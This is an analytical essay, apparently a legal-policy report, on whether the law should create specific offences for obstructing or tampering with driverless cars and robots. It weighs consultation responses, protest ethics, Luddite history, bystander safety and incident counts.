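FiveAI proposed new offences even though it recognised that they could draw wider attention to the malicious acts they prohibited. This concern was more serious in 2019 than it is today, because the cone campaign has since publicised its method far more widely than a statute probably would. Legislators could avoid publicising less familiar methods, such as jamming a particular signal, by prohibiting the result instead of listing the techniques.

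The commissions objected for a different reason. They considered existing law "good enough for now" and thought that legislating before anyone had experience of specific problems could make the law less clear, especially if a new offence failed to cover the behaviour in question. Supporters can now point to several years of experience, including the cone campaign and the attacks on passengers, so this objection is much weaker than it was.

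However, one influential supporter, the Faculty of Advocates, which represents Scottish barristers, has changed its mind. Although it generally opposed expanding the criminal law where existing offences would do, in 2019 it saw "a good argument" for re-enacting the law on interference with vehicles and infrastructure. In the later consultation, it opposed a new offence of causing death or serious injury in Scotland because the common law there was flexible enough. That reason does not apply where prosecutors depend on the exact words of a statute.

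### Interference that breaks nothing

An operator can lose the use of a car without damage to it, as with the cone in the quiet street. An offence of hindering an automated vehicle, like South Australia's or Singapore's, would close that gap in the law.

The British respondents worried more about electronic interference. Nominet, which runs the registry of .uk internet addresses, said someone might alter the data sent to a fleet so that many vehicles went to the same wrong place and gridlocked a city. The engineering company HORIBA MIRA pointed out that jamming could prevent a software update, and that tampering with map data could change a vehicle's route. The Bar Council, which represents barristers in England and Wales, explained that the law might not cover all such acts. Criminal damage applies only to tangible property, which seems to exclude networks and data, and the most relevant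 computer misuse offence would not apply to every method of interference.

Interfering with a road sign can cause problems for an automated vehicle even if the sign looks undamaged. The insurer Direct Line wanted the tampering offence to cover making a sign unreadable to a vehicle's sensors but still legible to people. Transport for London raised the case of temporary signs that someone has moved, which an automated vehicle might follow even though a human driver would notice something was wrong.

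An offence that requires neither damage nor danger may criminalise people who have done very little. The Chartered Institution of Highways and Transportation noted that pedestrians and cyclists sometimes move roadwork signs because contractors have left them across the path, and it did not want these people punished unduly. FiveAI similarly thought that the proposed offence of causing death or serious injury could follow from an act as trivial as scuffing white lines. It preferred to require some intention or awareness about the consequences.

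Supporters offered two ways to keep the law proportionate. Insurers including Aviva wanted the tampering offence to cover only parts that are material to the driving task. Cycling UK suggested a range of offences, with maximum penalties that reflect the actual or potential harm. The insurers' limit would exclude coning, the case a specific offence is supposed to address, because the cone is placed on the car's hood, which plays no part in driving. Cycling UK's approach would work better, because a legislature could punish coning with a small fine and keep prison for acts that endanger people.

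The large majorities in 2021 backed the wider tampering offence, which would protect brakes and sensors. Respondents who supported it cited the danger to passengers and other road users. The Society of Motor Manufacturers and Traders, for instance, wanted to make sure that "dangerous behaviour is appropriately criminalised". Stopping an empty car at the side of a quiet road is a nuisance to its operator, and the 2021 responses do not settle whether it should be a crime.

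### Services that regulators have approved

A robotaxi company needs permission to operate from an official body, which can examine evidence, hear objections and attach conditions. Someone who then stops the cars because they disagree with the decision is overruling it for everyone else without a mandate. Cruise made a similar complaint in 2023, when it accused the cone activists of obstructing free rides for late-night workers. South Australia and Singapore tie their offences to official approval.

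People who lose a ride may have few good alternatives. Britain's Disabled Persons Transport Advisory Committee told the commissions that fully autonomous vehicles could give new mobility to disabled people who cannot drive. Green told KQED that she had been anxious about driving since a serious car accident in childhood and had looked forward to this technology for years.

However, bus companies and building contractors also need permission for what they do, and they mostly rely on ordinary law when someone gets in their way. Approval makes a service lawful, but does not by itself show that the service needs a specific offence to protect it. The best reply is that some transport already has such an offence. England and Wales have an offence of tampering with railway infrastructure, which the commissions mentioned when they asked about protecting the beacons and networks that automated vehicles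 might use. The comparison works well for an attack on a system that controls a whole fleet, but less well for an attack on a single empty car, which can stop without endangering a trainload of people.

Relying on approval also raises the question of what the companies owe in return. In the first British consultation, 79 of the 94 respondents who answered wanted the commissions to review possible new corporate offences for developers whose wrongdoing causes death or serious injury. FiveAI opposed this, arguing that automated driving systems had no particular characteristics that justified regulating them differently from other products. That argument is in tension with the company's support for a special offence of bullying these systems.

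Regulators can also get things wrong. California's utilities commission expanded Cruise's permit in August 2023, and in the same month another state agency made the company halve its fleet. After the Fourth of July celebrations in 2026, San Francisco's mayor, Daniel Lurie, wrote to the state's transportation secretary that Waymos had become stuck in traffic lanes and brought traffic to a standstill. He wanted the company to "prove it before you deploy it". Supporters of a specific offence can fairly say that this is how to challenge an approval, since neither the agency nor the mayor physically interfered with a car. That is a good answer to a protester who wants robotaxis off the streets altogether, but it doesn't help someone standing next to a stalled car with an ambulance behind it, who doesn't object to the permit and only needs the car to move.

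## The case for relying on ordinary law

Supporters of ordinary law want the police to arrest people who smash robotaxis, threaten their passengers or stop the cars where a crash is likely. They see no need for a second set of crimes that apply only when the vehicle has no driver.

Only a small minority in the first British consultation opposed new offences, but it included organisations that would have had to apply them. The Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission report that the Metropolitan Police Service, which covers most of London, thought the suggestion "appears to introduce unnecessary duplication". The Crown Prosecution Service was broadly satisfied with existing law. Its main worry was hackers abroad, such as someone in China who breaks into the software of a vehicle in Britain, and a law against blocking robotaxis would not help with that.

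### Overlapping crimes

The RAC Foundation, a motoring research charity, complained that the statute book was "already overcrowded and prey to overlapping obligations". The Law Society of Scotland, the professional body for Scottish solicitors, advised generally against replicating criminal offences. If two offences cover the same act but carry different penalties, the sentence may depend on which one the prosecutor chooses.

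A new provision can also make existing law less certain. HORIBA MIRA gave an example in the later consultation, when the commissions asked whether the offence of causing danger to road users needed a defence for approved repair work. That offence already exempts people with "lawful authority or reasonable cause", but respondents disagreed about how the two exceptions relate, and on one reading a person needs both. A passer-by who pushed a robotaxi out of an ambulance's way would then be guilty however good her reason, because she has no official authority.

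An act is criminal only if it lacks "authority or cause", and HORIBA MIRA thought this wording already meant that it had to lack both. According to the Scottish Law Commission, the company feared that if Parliament spelled this out for automated vehicles alone, lawyers could argue that lacking either one was enough for every other vehicle.

This is a good reason to amend old offences instead of adding new ones. Some opponents of new offences were happy with that. Brake, a road safety charity, thought it "a good idea, to enable public understanding" if existing laws mentioned automated vehicles. The transport company FirstGroup also wanted to start by extending existing law on infrastructure. Parliament did this when it widened the tampering offence to cover software, so drivers of ordinary cars and operators of robotaxis can rely on the same section.

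### A robotaxi, a parked car and a bus driver

Heather Bradshaw-Martin of Humanity in Motion told the commissions that "there is no reason to treat this technology as exceptional". If someone slashes the tires of a parked car, its owner pays for new ones and cannot use the car until they arrive. A robotaxi company suffers the same kind of loss and can usually bear it more easily. Obstructing a bus can also hurt or frighten its driver, while an empty robotaxi has nobody inside, so it would be strange to punish people more severely for obstructing the robotaxi.

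The Faculty of Advocates made a similar argument when it turned against a new Scottish offence. It thought that treating all reckless conduct alike within Scots law mattered more than matching England's rules on automated vehicles. Another respondent, Nova Modus, wanted the offence of causing death or serious injury by interference to cover every kind of vehicle, but Parliament limited it to automated vehicles.

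Equal treatment is harder to defend when a robotaxi has a passenger. A bus driver can protect passengers by calling for help, talking to an attacker or driving away. Sherman Watson, whom two men trapped in a Waymo for about ten minutes, had no driver to do this. Giving passengers like him different protection from bus passengers would therefore not necessarily be unfair.

A legislature could still protect people like Watson by making it an offence to deliberately trap someone in any vehicle. This would also protect a bus passenger or a woman alone in her own car. The British proposal on taking vehicles without consent would likewise have covered all motor vehicles. Centaur Consulting, one of its few opponents, suspected that other laws already covered the problem but called the change "probably a good idea" if it was the simplest way to make the law clear.

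### Repairers, researchers and pedestrians

Richard Hindes, who supported new offences, warned that a badly worded one could stop anyone outside a small approved group from repairing a vehicle. Independent mechanics would then lose work, and manufacturers could gain a monopoly. He also asked what would happen to "white hat" hackers, who break into systems to find security flaws before criminals do.

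The motor industry's later comments suggest that Hindes had a point about repairs. The Society of Motor Manufacturers and Traders wanted a defence for repairs that the manufacturer had authorised. But it argued that the defence should not cover an unqualified repairer who did unnecessary work and caused an injury, even if the manufacturer had approved that type of work. FirstGroup accepted a defence for approved work as long as manufacturers did not use it to abuse their market position.

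An offence of confusing an automated vehicle could reach further still. The Transport Planning Society pointed out that a tall vehicle parked in front of a road sign might hide it from an automated vehicle, and said that this could not be a crime. Rosalind Readhead noted that even a new shop front might confuse one. Requiring intent would protect the shopkeeper and the driver of the parked vehicle, but a security researcher, who means to interfere, would need an exception. The law firm Pinsent Masons also saw a problem with intent, because people might not realise that their actions counted as tampering while the technology was new.

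The concern for pedestrians is that a law against obstruction could gradually become a law against crossing the road. Sustrans wanted automated vehicles to stop for people in the road in all circumstances, and said existing offences could deal with pedestrians who obstruct traffic. It opposed any measure that implied priority for vehicles some people might be unable to use. The Chartered Institution of Highways and Transportation thought it "somewhat exaggerated" to fear that people would step out because they "know" the vehicle will stop.

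These objections are to broad wording, and ordinary law can also be broad. A carefully drafted specific offence could be narrower than California's offence of tampering with a vehicle. But if it exempted mechanics, researchers, people crossing the road and people preventing harm, much of what remained would be damage, danger and deliberate obstruction, most of which is already criminal. The conduct it newly criminalised would mainly be harmless stops, such as the cone in the quiet street.

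A broad offence would also leave prosecutors to choose among many possible defendants. An offence of hindering a robotaxi could cover an activist who puts a traffic cone on the hood, a drunk man who sits on it and a teenager who jumps in front of the car for fun. The police are unlikely to pursue all of them, and the activist may be the easiest to find because she has posted a video. Prosecutors have similar discretion over existing offences such as obstructing a street, so this is more a reason to draft the law narrowly than a problem specific to robotaxi laws.

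### Jail for a protester, a civil penalty for a company

A protester who maliciously blocks an occupied robotaxi in California may be guilty of obstruction, a misdemeanour that can carry a jail term. If a robotaxi blocks a fire engine, the company faces at most a civil penalty under the state's law on emergencies, Senate Bill 1246. The bill became law on 30 September 2026, according to CalMatters' *SB 1246* (2026). IBTimes UK's *California Robotaxi Law 2028* (2026) explains that from July 2028 a city or county can sue for up to $10,000 if a vehicle blocks emergency crews for more than 30 minutes. The maximum penalty equals roughly 20 cents for each ride Waymo gives in California on an average day.

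A protester who blocks a robotaxi can face criminal charges when a company whose robotaxi blocks a fire engine does not, because the protester means to stop the car. The difference looks unfair, since delaying a fire engine can kill people and delaying a robotaxi usually makes someone a few minutes late. But a robotaxi that stops in front of a fire engine has usually done so because its software could not find a way to continue, which nobody at the company wanted. A motorist whose engine failed in the same place would not normally be a criminal either.

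The comparison is better when a company has taken a foreseeable risk. During San Francisco's power outage in December 2025, responders trying to reach robotaxi companies faced delays of up to 53 minutes, according to the Office of Senator Dave Cortese. The companies did not intend these delays, but they decide how many people answer their emergency lines. English law can punish an individual who puts an object in the road without thinking about an obvious danger. It is fair to ask why a company should face only a civil penalty for putting hundreds of cars on the road without planning for an obvious emergency.

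A related dispute arose in California in 2024 over a bill by Assemblymember Phil Ting. He had proposed that police ticket companies for their driverless cars' traffic violations, but he changed the bill so that officers would send a notice to the Department of Motor Vehicles instead. Peter Finn of the Teamsters, a union that represents commercial drivers, said human drivers would also like "a courtesy note instead of an expensive ticket". Aaron Peskin, then president of San Francisco's Board of Supervisors, said that "machines will be treated better than people", Mission Local reported.

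Intent cannot explain that difference, because neither a careless driver nor a robotaxi company means to make an illegal turn. Ting's reasoning was practical, in that he thought billion-dollar companies would treat tickets as a cost of doing business. The Judicial Council, which runs California's courts, said that penalties such as suspending a driver's licence or taking money from wages did not clearly apply to manufacturers, and that the department could alert them faster than a court. These are reasonable grounds for using a regulator, which can do things a traffic court cannot, such as make Cruise halve its fleet. But they do not explain why the company should pay nothing for an individual violation, and if a fine is too small to matter, the state can raise it.

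In the British consultation, BMW, like FiveAI, seemed more comfortable with applying criminal law to others than to developers. It listed seven statutes it wanted updated to deal with hackers, but warned that a new offence for developers might lead them to deploy their systems in other countries.

Still, the protester's possible jail term comes from California's ordinary law, so it would remain even if the state rejected a specific offence. A specific offence could also be milder, as in Singapore, where it carries only a fine. The asymmetry between bystanders and companies is therefore a better argument against harsh sentences for bystanders, or for tougher rules for companies, than against specific offences.

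### Small acts that nobody prosecutes

Critics of relying on ordinary law usually reply that the police rarely enforce it for small acts. Waymo's 2018 tests in Arizona provide some evidence for this. People threw rocks at its vehicles at least four times, and a man slashed the tires of one at an intersection. According to an Arizona Republic investigation cited by The Independent, many other incidents may have gone unreported because Waymo wanted to limit its dealings with the police.

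That June, a man in the Phoenix suburb of Chandler drove up close to Waymo vehicles, made faces at them and swerved into another lane without regard for other traffic. Phoenix New Times reported that Waymo showed the police its video but would not give them a copy. The company said it was concerned about his behaviour but did not want to prosecute. Swerving through traffic is dangerous whatever the other cars are, so a lack of applicable offences was probably not why he avoided prosecution.

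When people interfere with its delivery robots, Serve Robotics does not call the police or try to identify those responsible unless the situation is dangerous, according to its chief executive, Ali Kashani. He put such incidents at under 1 percent of 100,000 trips, which could still mean several hundred. Semafor's *Robot companies contend with human mischief* (2026) reports that the robots can survive being kicked over and that cleaners remove unwanted graffiti at night. Coco, a competitor, fits its robots with an alarm to deter tampering. Executives at both companies said the incidents were too rare to be a notable cost.

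Serve's policy of not calling the police is evidence that one operator can manage without a new criminal law, and such a law would change little if Serve kept that policy. But Serve has a commercial reason to be tolerant, because its business depends partly on people liking its robots. The robots also carry food instead of passengers, and the same policy would be a poor one for a robotaxi with a frightened person inside.

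Ordinary law worked for Serve when people did more than kick a robot over. Two people tried to steal one of its food delivery robots in Los Angeles in 2023. The police treated the case as grand theft, and a court convicted both people. Engadget's *A food delivery robot's footage led to a criminal conviction in LA* reports that Serve gave the police video both voluntarily and in response to a subpoena. Detective Chica Estrella, who worked on the case, told 404 Media that there was no way to identify the culprits without the video.

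Operators also have a good deal of control over which cases go ahead, because they hold the video. The Los Angeles police said that robot companies supply footage only when they are the victims of a crime, according to Westside Today's *Serve Robotics Gave Footage to LAPD After Attempted “Bot-Napping”* (2023). Watson could not get Waymo's video of the attack on him. A specific offence would not solve that problem unless the law also required operators to release the evidence.

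The reply is right that many small acts go unpunished, but most of these cases do not show that a missing offence is the reason. Better evidence would be a case in which police had a suspect and video, the operator wanted charges, and the prosecutor still could not find a suitable crime. The egg-throwing in Denver comes closest, because prosecutors there have had to consider whether egg on a car counts as damage. An offence of hindering a robotaxi would make that question unnecessary, but it would make no difference in the case of the man in Chandler, whom Waymo did not want to prosecute.

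## The case for leaving the public able to stop machines

Some people think the law should preserve a bystander's power to stop a driverless car, even against the wishes of the company that owns it. They tend to conflate three arguments: that residents never agreed to have the technology tested on their streets, that stopping a car is a legitimate form of protest, and that somebody on the spot must be able to halt a machine that is doing harm. A person can accept any one of these and reject the others, and the three justify quite different acts.

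### Testing without consent

Safe Street Rebel, the group behind San Francisco's cone campaign, objected to companies using the city as a testing ground. One member told Mission Local that people can "choose what technology we want in our society". Manissa Maharawal, an American University professor who has studied protests against the city's tech industry, told NPR that companies try things out there "with very little input from anyone who lives here".

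Other residents complained through official channels. Nordhoff (2023), in *Understanding and addressing the resistance towards autonomous vehicles (AVs)*, analysed 325 comments that San Franciscans sent to the California Public Utilities Commission between February 2020 and August 2023. The comments concerned the plan to let robotaxis charge fares. Nordhoff sorted them into themes, then used software to count the sentences that contained at least two keywords for a theme. These were the most common themes in the 2,283 sentences:

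| Theme | Sentences |
| --- | --- |
| Collisions, near misses and other conflicts | 76 |
| No driver to make eye contact with or shout at | 76 |
| Congestion and blocked traffic | 52 |
| Poor access for disabled people | 51 |
| Cameras and privacy | 42 |
| Unpredictable driving | 26 |
| Lack of public say | 25 |

The counts are only a rough guide. The count for illegal driving is zero, although Nordhoff quotes residents who saw the cars run a stop sign and park in a bus stop. The study also quotes eight people who thought the cars make streets safer, but the count for that view is one. The commenters chose to write in and could read earlier comments, and most had never ridden in a robotaxi.

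"We did not consent to this," one resident wrote, and others called themselves guinea pigs and lab rats. Another complained that if self-driving cars ever became safe, it would be thanks to thousands of San Franciscans whom the companies had endangered and would never pay.

The complaint about consent is stronger if it concerns the community as a whole than if it requires each person on the street to agree. Nobody asks pedestrians to agree to learner drivers or heavier trucks, and if every resident had a veto, no new kind of vehicle could use a public road. Nordhoff cites research on wind energy which found that local people resist less when they share fairly in the costs and benefits, have a fair chance to take part in the decision, and trust the outsiders behind the project.

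San Francisco could reasonably complain on the second of those points. As one of the activists told Mission Local, a statewide commission, not the city's elected Board of Supervisors, decided whether the cars could be on the city's streets. Residents could comment, but the commission was free to disregard their comments.

However, a complaint about how officials made a decision is a reason to change how they make the next one. It doesn't imply that an individual resident may stop a passing car. Nordhoff suggests studying whether citizens' juries would ease residents' concerns. A state could also give cities a vote or require companies to publish more data.

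The argument also depends on how dangerous the cars are compared with what they replace. One cyclist told the commission that human drivers had hit them several times and that they felt much safer around driverless cars. Nobody had asked that cyclist to consent to the risk from human drivers. The word "testing" also describes Waymo's large commercial service less well now than it did in 2023, though it still fits a company putting its first driverless cars on the road.

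### Coning as civil disobedience

A protester can accept that the commission had the authority to decide and still break the law to oppose its decision. The usual account of when this is justified comes from the American philosopher John Rawls. He defined civil disobedience as a public, nonviolent and conscientious breach of law that aims to change a law or policy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Civil Disobedience*, he also expected protesters to accept the legal consequences, as evidence that they respect the rule of law in general. To be justified, in his view, they must be opposing a serious and long-standing injustice and must have no better option left. (He also wanted minority groups with similar grievances to coordinate their protests, which has little bearing on traffic cones.)

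The cone campaign meets some of these conditions.

| Condition | What the activists did | Met? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Breach of law | Coned cars, which is probably tampering in California | Probably |
| Conscientious, aimed at policy | Timed the campaign to the commission's vote | Yes |
| Public act | Announced it, posted videos and took a reporter along | Mostly |
| Named participants | Wore masks and withheld their names | No |
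| Nonviolent | Hurt nobody and tried to avoid occupied cars | Mostly |
| Acceptance of punishment | Rode off before anyone arrived | No |
| Last resort | Started before the commission had voted | Doubtful |
| Serious injustice | Opposed a transport policy and their lack of say in it | Doubtful |

The activists had no quarrel with the law against tampering with cars, but that does not matter. Philosophers use the term "indirect civil disobedience" for breaking one law to protest something else, and most of them accept the practice. People who hold a sit-in against a war, for example, do not usually object to the law of trespass.

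Anonymity is a bigger problem. The activists would speak to NPR only if it withheld their names, because they did not know whether coning was legal. Rawls thought civil disobedience had to be open because its purpose is to address the public. Some later philosophers count a covert act as civil disobedience if the person takes responsibility afterwards, as Edward Snowden did after leaking documents about American surveillance. Safe Street Rebel took responsibility as a group, but the campaign fails this looser test because no court can summon a group of unnamed people.

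The police had not said whether the act was a crime, so a defender could fairly reply that nobody can accept punishment for an act that may not be one. But a member could have given her name and waited for the technician so that a court could decide, and a test case would have been useful to both sides.

The cone campaign was nonviolent in the ordinary sense. Some philosophers also require civil disobedience to persuade rather than coerce, and stopping a car by force looks coercive. But Martin Luther King Jr. came to think that appeals to conscience needed "some form of constructive coercive power" behind them. In any case, the cones put little pressure on the companies and worked mainly as a joke. One organiser told NPR that the group wanted "a funny image that could captivate people".

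The activists had lawful options when they began, in the week before the scheduled vote, because the commission was still taking comments. Their case was stronger after the commission approved the permits over the city's opposition, but the city was still challenging that decision.

Rawls's condition about injustice is the hardest for people who stop machines to meet. He had in mind clear violations of basic liberties, such as racial segregation. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin applied a similar limit to protests against nuclear weapons, arguing that the protests were unjustified insofar as they rested on a judgment about policy. Allowing a driverless taxi service to operate looks much more like a policy decision than like segregation. Robert Goodin, another philosopher, objected that the line between justice and policy is arbitrary, but anyone who drops it needs some other way to decide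 which grievances justify breaking the law.

In *A Duty to Resist*, the philosopher Candice Delmas (2018) defends "uncivil disobedience", meaning principled lawbreaking that is covert, evasive, anonymous, violent or deliberately offensive. She argues that it can be justified, and sometimes morally required, even in a legitimate democracy, so she would not condemn the activists for wearing masks. Putting a cone on a car and riding away would be a very mild case of uncivil disobedience. One of her own examples is José Bové, a French campaigner who leads a group of more than 6,000 people pledged to destroy genetically modified crops.

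But Delmas defends resistance to injustice, and she does not treat every unpopular decision as unjust. Her cases include segregation in the American South and Saudi Arabia's former ban on women driving. She counts a law as unjust if it violates norms such as due process and respect for everyone as an equal. It is hard to say that a permit violates such norms when a commission granted it after three years of public comments, however little weight it gave them. Her argument removes the objection to anonymity, but the activists still have to show that the permit was unjust, as they did under Rawls.

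Even a successful defence of coning as civil disobedience would not show that it should be legal. On Rawls's account, protesters break a law and accept the penalty, which they cannot do if there is no law to break. The defence is more relevant to how severe the penalty should be. Dworkin thought governments had a special responsibility to be lenient with people who break the law out of conscience, sometimes by not prosecuting them. The legal scholar Kent Greenawalt set out the opposing case, that officials who excuse justified lawbreaking will sometimes excuse the wrong people, and that the public may draw the wrong lesson even when officials choose correctly.

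The severity of the penalty also affects whether people protest openly. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, it is unreasonable to expect protesters to volunteer for very long sentences. A legislature that wants activists to protest openly therefore has a reason to keep the penalty small for stopping a machine without causing harm.

### The Luddites

Parliament tried the opposite approach in 1812, when it made breaking certain machines punishable by death. The law targeted the Luddites, textile workers in the English Midlands and North who had been smashing machinery since 1811.

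In *The machine breakers*, the historian Eric Hobsbawm (1952) described much of the Luddites' activity as "collective bargaining by riot" rather than the hatred of technology that "Luddite" now implies. Workers in Nottinghamshire, Leicestershire and Derbyshire attacked old knitting frames as well as new ones to force their employers to make concessions on wages and other matters. Unions barely existed in these trades, and the knitters worked in scattered cottages, often on frames they rented from their employers. An ordinary strike was difficult to organise and easy to defeat, but breaking the frames stopped production even if some knitters were willing to work.

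Other workers did object to the machines themselves, but only to some of them. In Lancashire in 1778–80, they spared spinning machines with 24 spindles or fewer and destroyed the larger ones, which were suitable only for factories. Hobsbawm thought they were resisting the machine in the hands of the capitalist more than technical progress itself.

Hobsbawm also thought machine-breaking worked better than people assume. In the 1740s, miners in the Northumberland coalfield rioted, burned pithead machinery and won a sizeable wage rise. After farm labourers wrecked threshing machines in 1830, the machines did not return on anything like the old scale. The workers could not stop industrial capitalism, and Hobsbawm admitted that some of their success may have been due to employers who also disliked the machines.

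Coning resembles this bargaining because the activists used cars to pressure people who had power over them. But a knitter's employer could end the dispute by raising wages, while Waymo and Cruise could not give Safe Street Rebel what it wanted without giving up their business in the city, and the commission decided on permits. Breaking machines also worked best against small local employers, and a few cones a night cost Alphabet very little. A ride-hailing driver who blocked robotaxis to protect his income would be closer to the Luddites, though unlike most of them he would have a vote.

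In response, Parliament created a specific offence for damaging machines used to make stockings and lace. According to The Statutes Project's *The Frame Breaking Act*, the law imposed the death penalty on anyone who maliciously broke one of these machines, or who damaged one intending to make it useless. People who had someone else's frame in their house had to report any damage to the owner within 24 hours, if the owner or an agent lived within twelve miles, and go before a magistrate within 48 hours. Those who failed to do so faced a fine and imprisonment.

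Opponents of the 1812 bill to make frame-breaking a capital crime doubted that it would work. In the Commons debate recorded in Hansard's *HC Deb 20 February 1812 vol 21 cc859-66*, a member named Hutchinson said that the offence was already punishable by transportation to a penal colony, and that witnesses had not come forward. He expected them to be even more reluctant if their evidence could get someone hanged. Sir A. Piggott thought the bill might give offenders a reason to kill witnesses. Richard Ryder, the minister in charge, said he was proposing it "not in the certainty, but in the hope" that it would end the disturbances. Lord Byron spoke against the bill in the House of Lords a week later, according to History of Information's *Lord Byron Defends the Luddites in his Maiden Speech*.

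Hutchinson was right that people would protect the Luddites. Hobsbawm writes that nobody in Nottinghamshire denounced any of them, although many small masters must have known who had broken their frames. Parliament replaced the death penalty for frame-breaking with transportation for between seven years and life in 1813 (The Statutes Project, *The Frame Breaking Act*), then restored the death penalty in 1817 (The Statutes Project, *Punishment of Persons Destroying Stocking or Lace Frames*).

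This history is a better warning against savage punishments than against specific offences in general. Singapore's maximum fine of S$5,000 for hindering an approved driverless vehicle is unlikely to give offenders a reason to kill witnesses. The more useful precedent may be a circular that Lord Melbourne sent in 1830 to magistrates who had been advising farmers to stop using threshing machines. He told them that machines were "as much entitled to the protection of the Law" as other property. Supporters of ordinary law could fully agree with him, since he was asking for equal protection.

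### Bystanders as a safeguard

The argument for distributed oversight is that bystanders can sometimes see a danger that a machine's software and the company's staff have missed. This holds even for people with no grievance against the companies. Suppose a robotaxi is rolling slowly toward an open manhole that its software has not detected. The car sends no request for help, so none of the company's remote staff is looking, but a woman on the sidewalk can see both the car and the hole.

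A bystander is useful because she is already near the car, and on a busy street there are many others like her. She does not work for the company, so she has no commercial reason to keep the car moving, and she can see what is happening without its wireless connection. The car may hurt her, so she also has a strong reason to pay attention. A software fault can leave the remote staff unaware of a problem, and a lost connection can leave them unable to help. A bystander can still halt the car in either case, which makes her a safeguard that no single failure at the company removes.

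Bystanders used to be able to shout at a driver to stop. One resident quoted by Nordhoff thought human drivers were dangerous too, but said that at least there was someone to "yell at to stop". When companies remove the driver without providing a substitute, a person who sees a danger has to use her body or an object instead. An act that would legally count as interference may then be the only way left to do something people have always been free to do.

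Bystanders can add to the operator's own precautions but cannot replace them. There may be nobody around at three in the morning, and nobody on the ground can safely stop a drone. A person who steps in front of a car relies on its sensors to detect her, so a fault that keeps the car from detecting the manhole might also keep it from detecting her.

People sometimes need to move a machine rather than stop it, because a stationary robot can also be dangerous. In *Co-designing Accessible Public Robots*, Han, Li and colleagues (2024) interviewed 15 people with mobility disabilities, most of them wheelchair users, about sidewalk robots. All 15 were worried about curb cuts, the small ramps between sidewalk and road. The study recounts how a delivery robot stopped on a curb cut and blocked a wheelchair user who was trying to cross the road.

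Several of the interviewees wanted a button or voice command that would send a robot off the sidewalk. Two wanted a direct line to the operator if a robot malfunctioned, but recognised that staff might not always answer. The researchers concluded that in that case the robot should tell passers-by how to disable it temporarily and move it out of the way. One man said he might knock over a robot that blocked his path. The interviewees were mostly imagining encounters from videos and pictures, so the study shows what they want but not how well bystanders would use such controls. It is still good evidence that some people need this power more than others, because a wheelchair user who leaves the sidewalk to get around a stalled robot may be unable to get back on.

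### A faulty car and a sound one

Oversight justifies stopping a car because of what that car is doing. It therefore covers the woman by the manhole and someone who pushes a stalled robotaxi out of an ambulance's way. It also justifies stopping a robotaxi that is working as designed but driving into the middle of a shooting.

The case for letting the public stop machines does not cover putting a traffic cone on a properly working car as a protest. Under Safe Street Rebel's rules, members looked for empty cars and avoided bus stops and intersections, so that their protest would cause as little trouble as possible. This care was to their credit as protesters, but it meant they chose the cars that least needed stopping. Someone trying to prevent harm would be most concerned about a car that had stopped in an intersection or had a passenger in danger.

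A bystander's advantage is that she can see one car in one place. She is no better placed than anyone else to judge whether a whole fleet is too dangerous to operate, which takes crash records and mileage. This weakens the argument the group could make from the hundreds of near misses and blunders it had catalogued, that every car runs the same defective software and so stopping any of them might prevent harm. Even if the fleet were faulty, stopping one car for ten minutes would do little about it, whereas a regulator can ground every car.

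Protest may even weaken the safeguard. If most of the people who stop robotaxis are activists or pranksters, operators have a reason to make their cars harder to stop, and the police have a reason to suspect anyone who stands in front of one. A person who stopped a car to protect a child would then be less likely to get the benefit of the doubt.

### Voters and riders

Critics of civil disobedience have long complained that it lets a minority that has lost the argument impose its view on everyone else. Safe Street Rebel fits this description fairly well. Four people on bicycles decided which cars would run on Steiner Street that night. Nobody had elected them, and because they were anonymous, nobody could question or sue them. They also did not speak for all cyclists, since two readers who cycle commented on Mission Local's article that they preferred driverless cars to human drivers.

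Even sympathetic philosophers see a difficulty in acting for people who have not asked for it. A reviewer of Delmas's *A Duty to Resist* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews asks how far oppressed people have a right to refuse to be represented in a struggle. The same question applies, with much less at stake, to the residents whom the activists claimed to defend. Defenders of disruptive protest usually answer that it can improve democratic debate by putting a neglected issue on the public agenda. The cones drew attention, but newspapers, city officials and hundreds of commenters were already discussing robotaxis.

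It is less clear that the activists were defying a democratic decision. California's elected governor appoints the commissioners, but voters do not choose them directly, and San Francisco's elected government opposed the permits. Still, the state overruled the city under rules that the city's residents can vote to change. The city's opposition to the permits also did not mean it supported the cones. Its transportation agency, which had complained repeatedly about stalled robotaxis, said it did not endorse "ANY actions" that might disable more of them.

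These objections are much weaker against a bystander who stops a car to prevent harm. The commission's approval of a taxi service did not cover driving into manholes, so she is not trying to overrule the commission. She can also explain her actions to the police afterwards, and the car has probably filmed what happened.

The riders' complaint is the hardest to reconcile with the consent argument. If it is wrong to expose residents to a risk they did not agree to, it is also wrong to strand a passenger who did not agree to stop. The woman who swore at the activists from inside a Waymo had a better claim than they did, because they had singled out her car. A stop can be worse for a disabled rider, since someone who is blind or cannot walk far may be unable to get out in the middle of a street and find another way home.

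Disabled people are on both sides of this dispute, however. A blind commenter told the commission they feared a robotaxi would hit them and their guide dog, and others complained that the cars never pulled up properly to the curb or had no one to help passengers in. In the study of sidewalk robots, four-fifths of the participants were interested in using delivery robots, even though they worried about meeting them on the sidewalk. Han and colleagues found that the same person may want reliable service when she orders something and also want to be able to move a robot that blocks her ramp.

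A rider's objection is weaker when the car is in trouble, because most passengers would want a stranger to stop a car heading for a hole. But they would be relying on the stranger's judgment, and a mistaken stop could leave them stuck in traffic or shut in with a hostile crowd outside. The two men who blocked Amina Green's Waymo to get her phone number did so by standing in front of it, as a rescuer would.

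## How much harm interference does and whether punishment prevents it

Nobody publishes a full count of how often people block or attack autonomous systems. Federal rules require American robotaxi companies to report crashes (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026, *Rise of the machines*), but standing in front of a car and refusing to move does not count as a crash. Victims do not always tell the police either. In 2024, two men blocked a woman's robotaxi and asked for her phone number. She told NBC Bay Area that she had not filed a report because she did not think the police would do anything.

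The counts that do exist each cover one place, one company or one suspect.

| Place and period | Count | Who counted | Main gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chandler, Arizona, two years to late 2018 | 21 cases of harassment | A newspaper, from police records | Cases Waymo did not report |
| San Francisco, one night in July 2023 | About 10 conings | The activists | Other nights |
| San Francisco, 24–26 June 2024 | 20 cars with slashed tires | Police | Other suspects |
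| San Francisco, July and August 2025 | 4 attacks | Prosecutors | Other suspects |
| Denver, September to November 2026 | About 30 eggings | Police | Other suspects |
| Serve's delivery robots, to April 2026 | Under 1% of 100,000 trips | The company | Exact number and severity |

Three suspects account for all 54 incidents in the police and prosecutors' figures, so one determined person can add a lot to a city's total. The figures don't prove that a few people do most of the harm, because the authorities made each count while pursuing a particular suspect.

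### Burned cars and slashed tires

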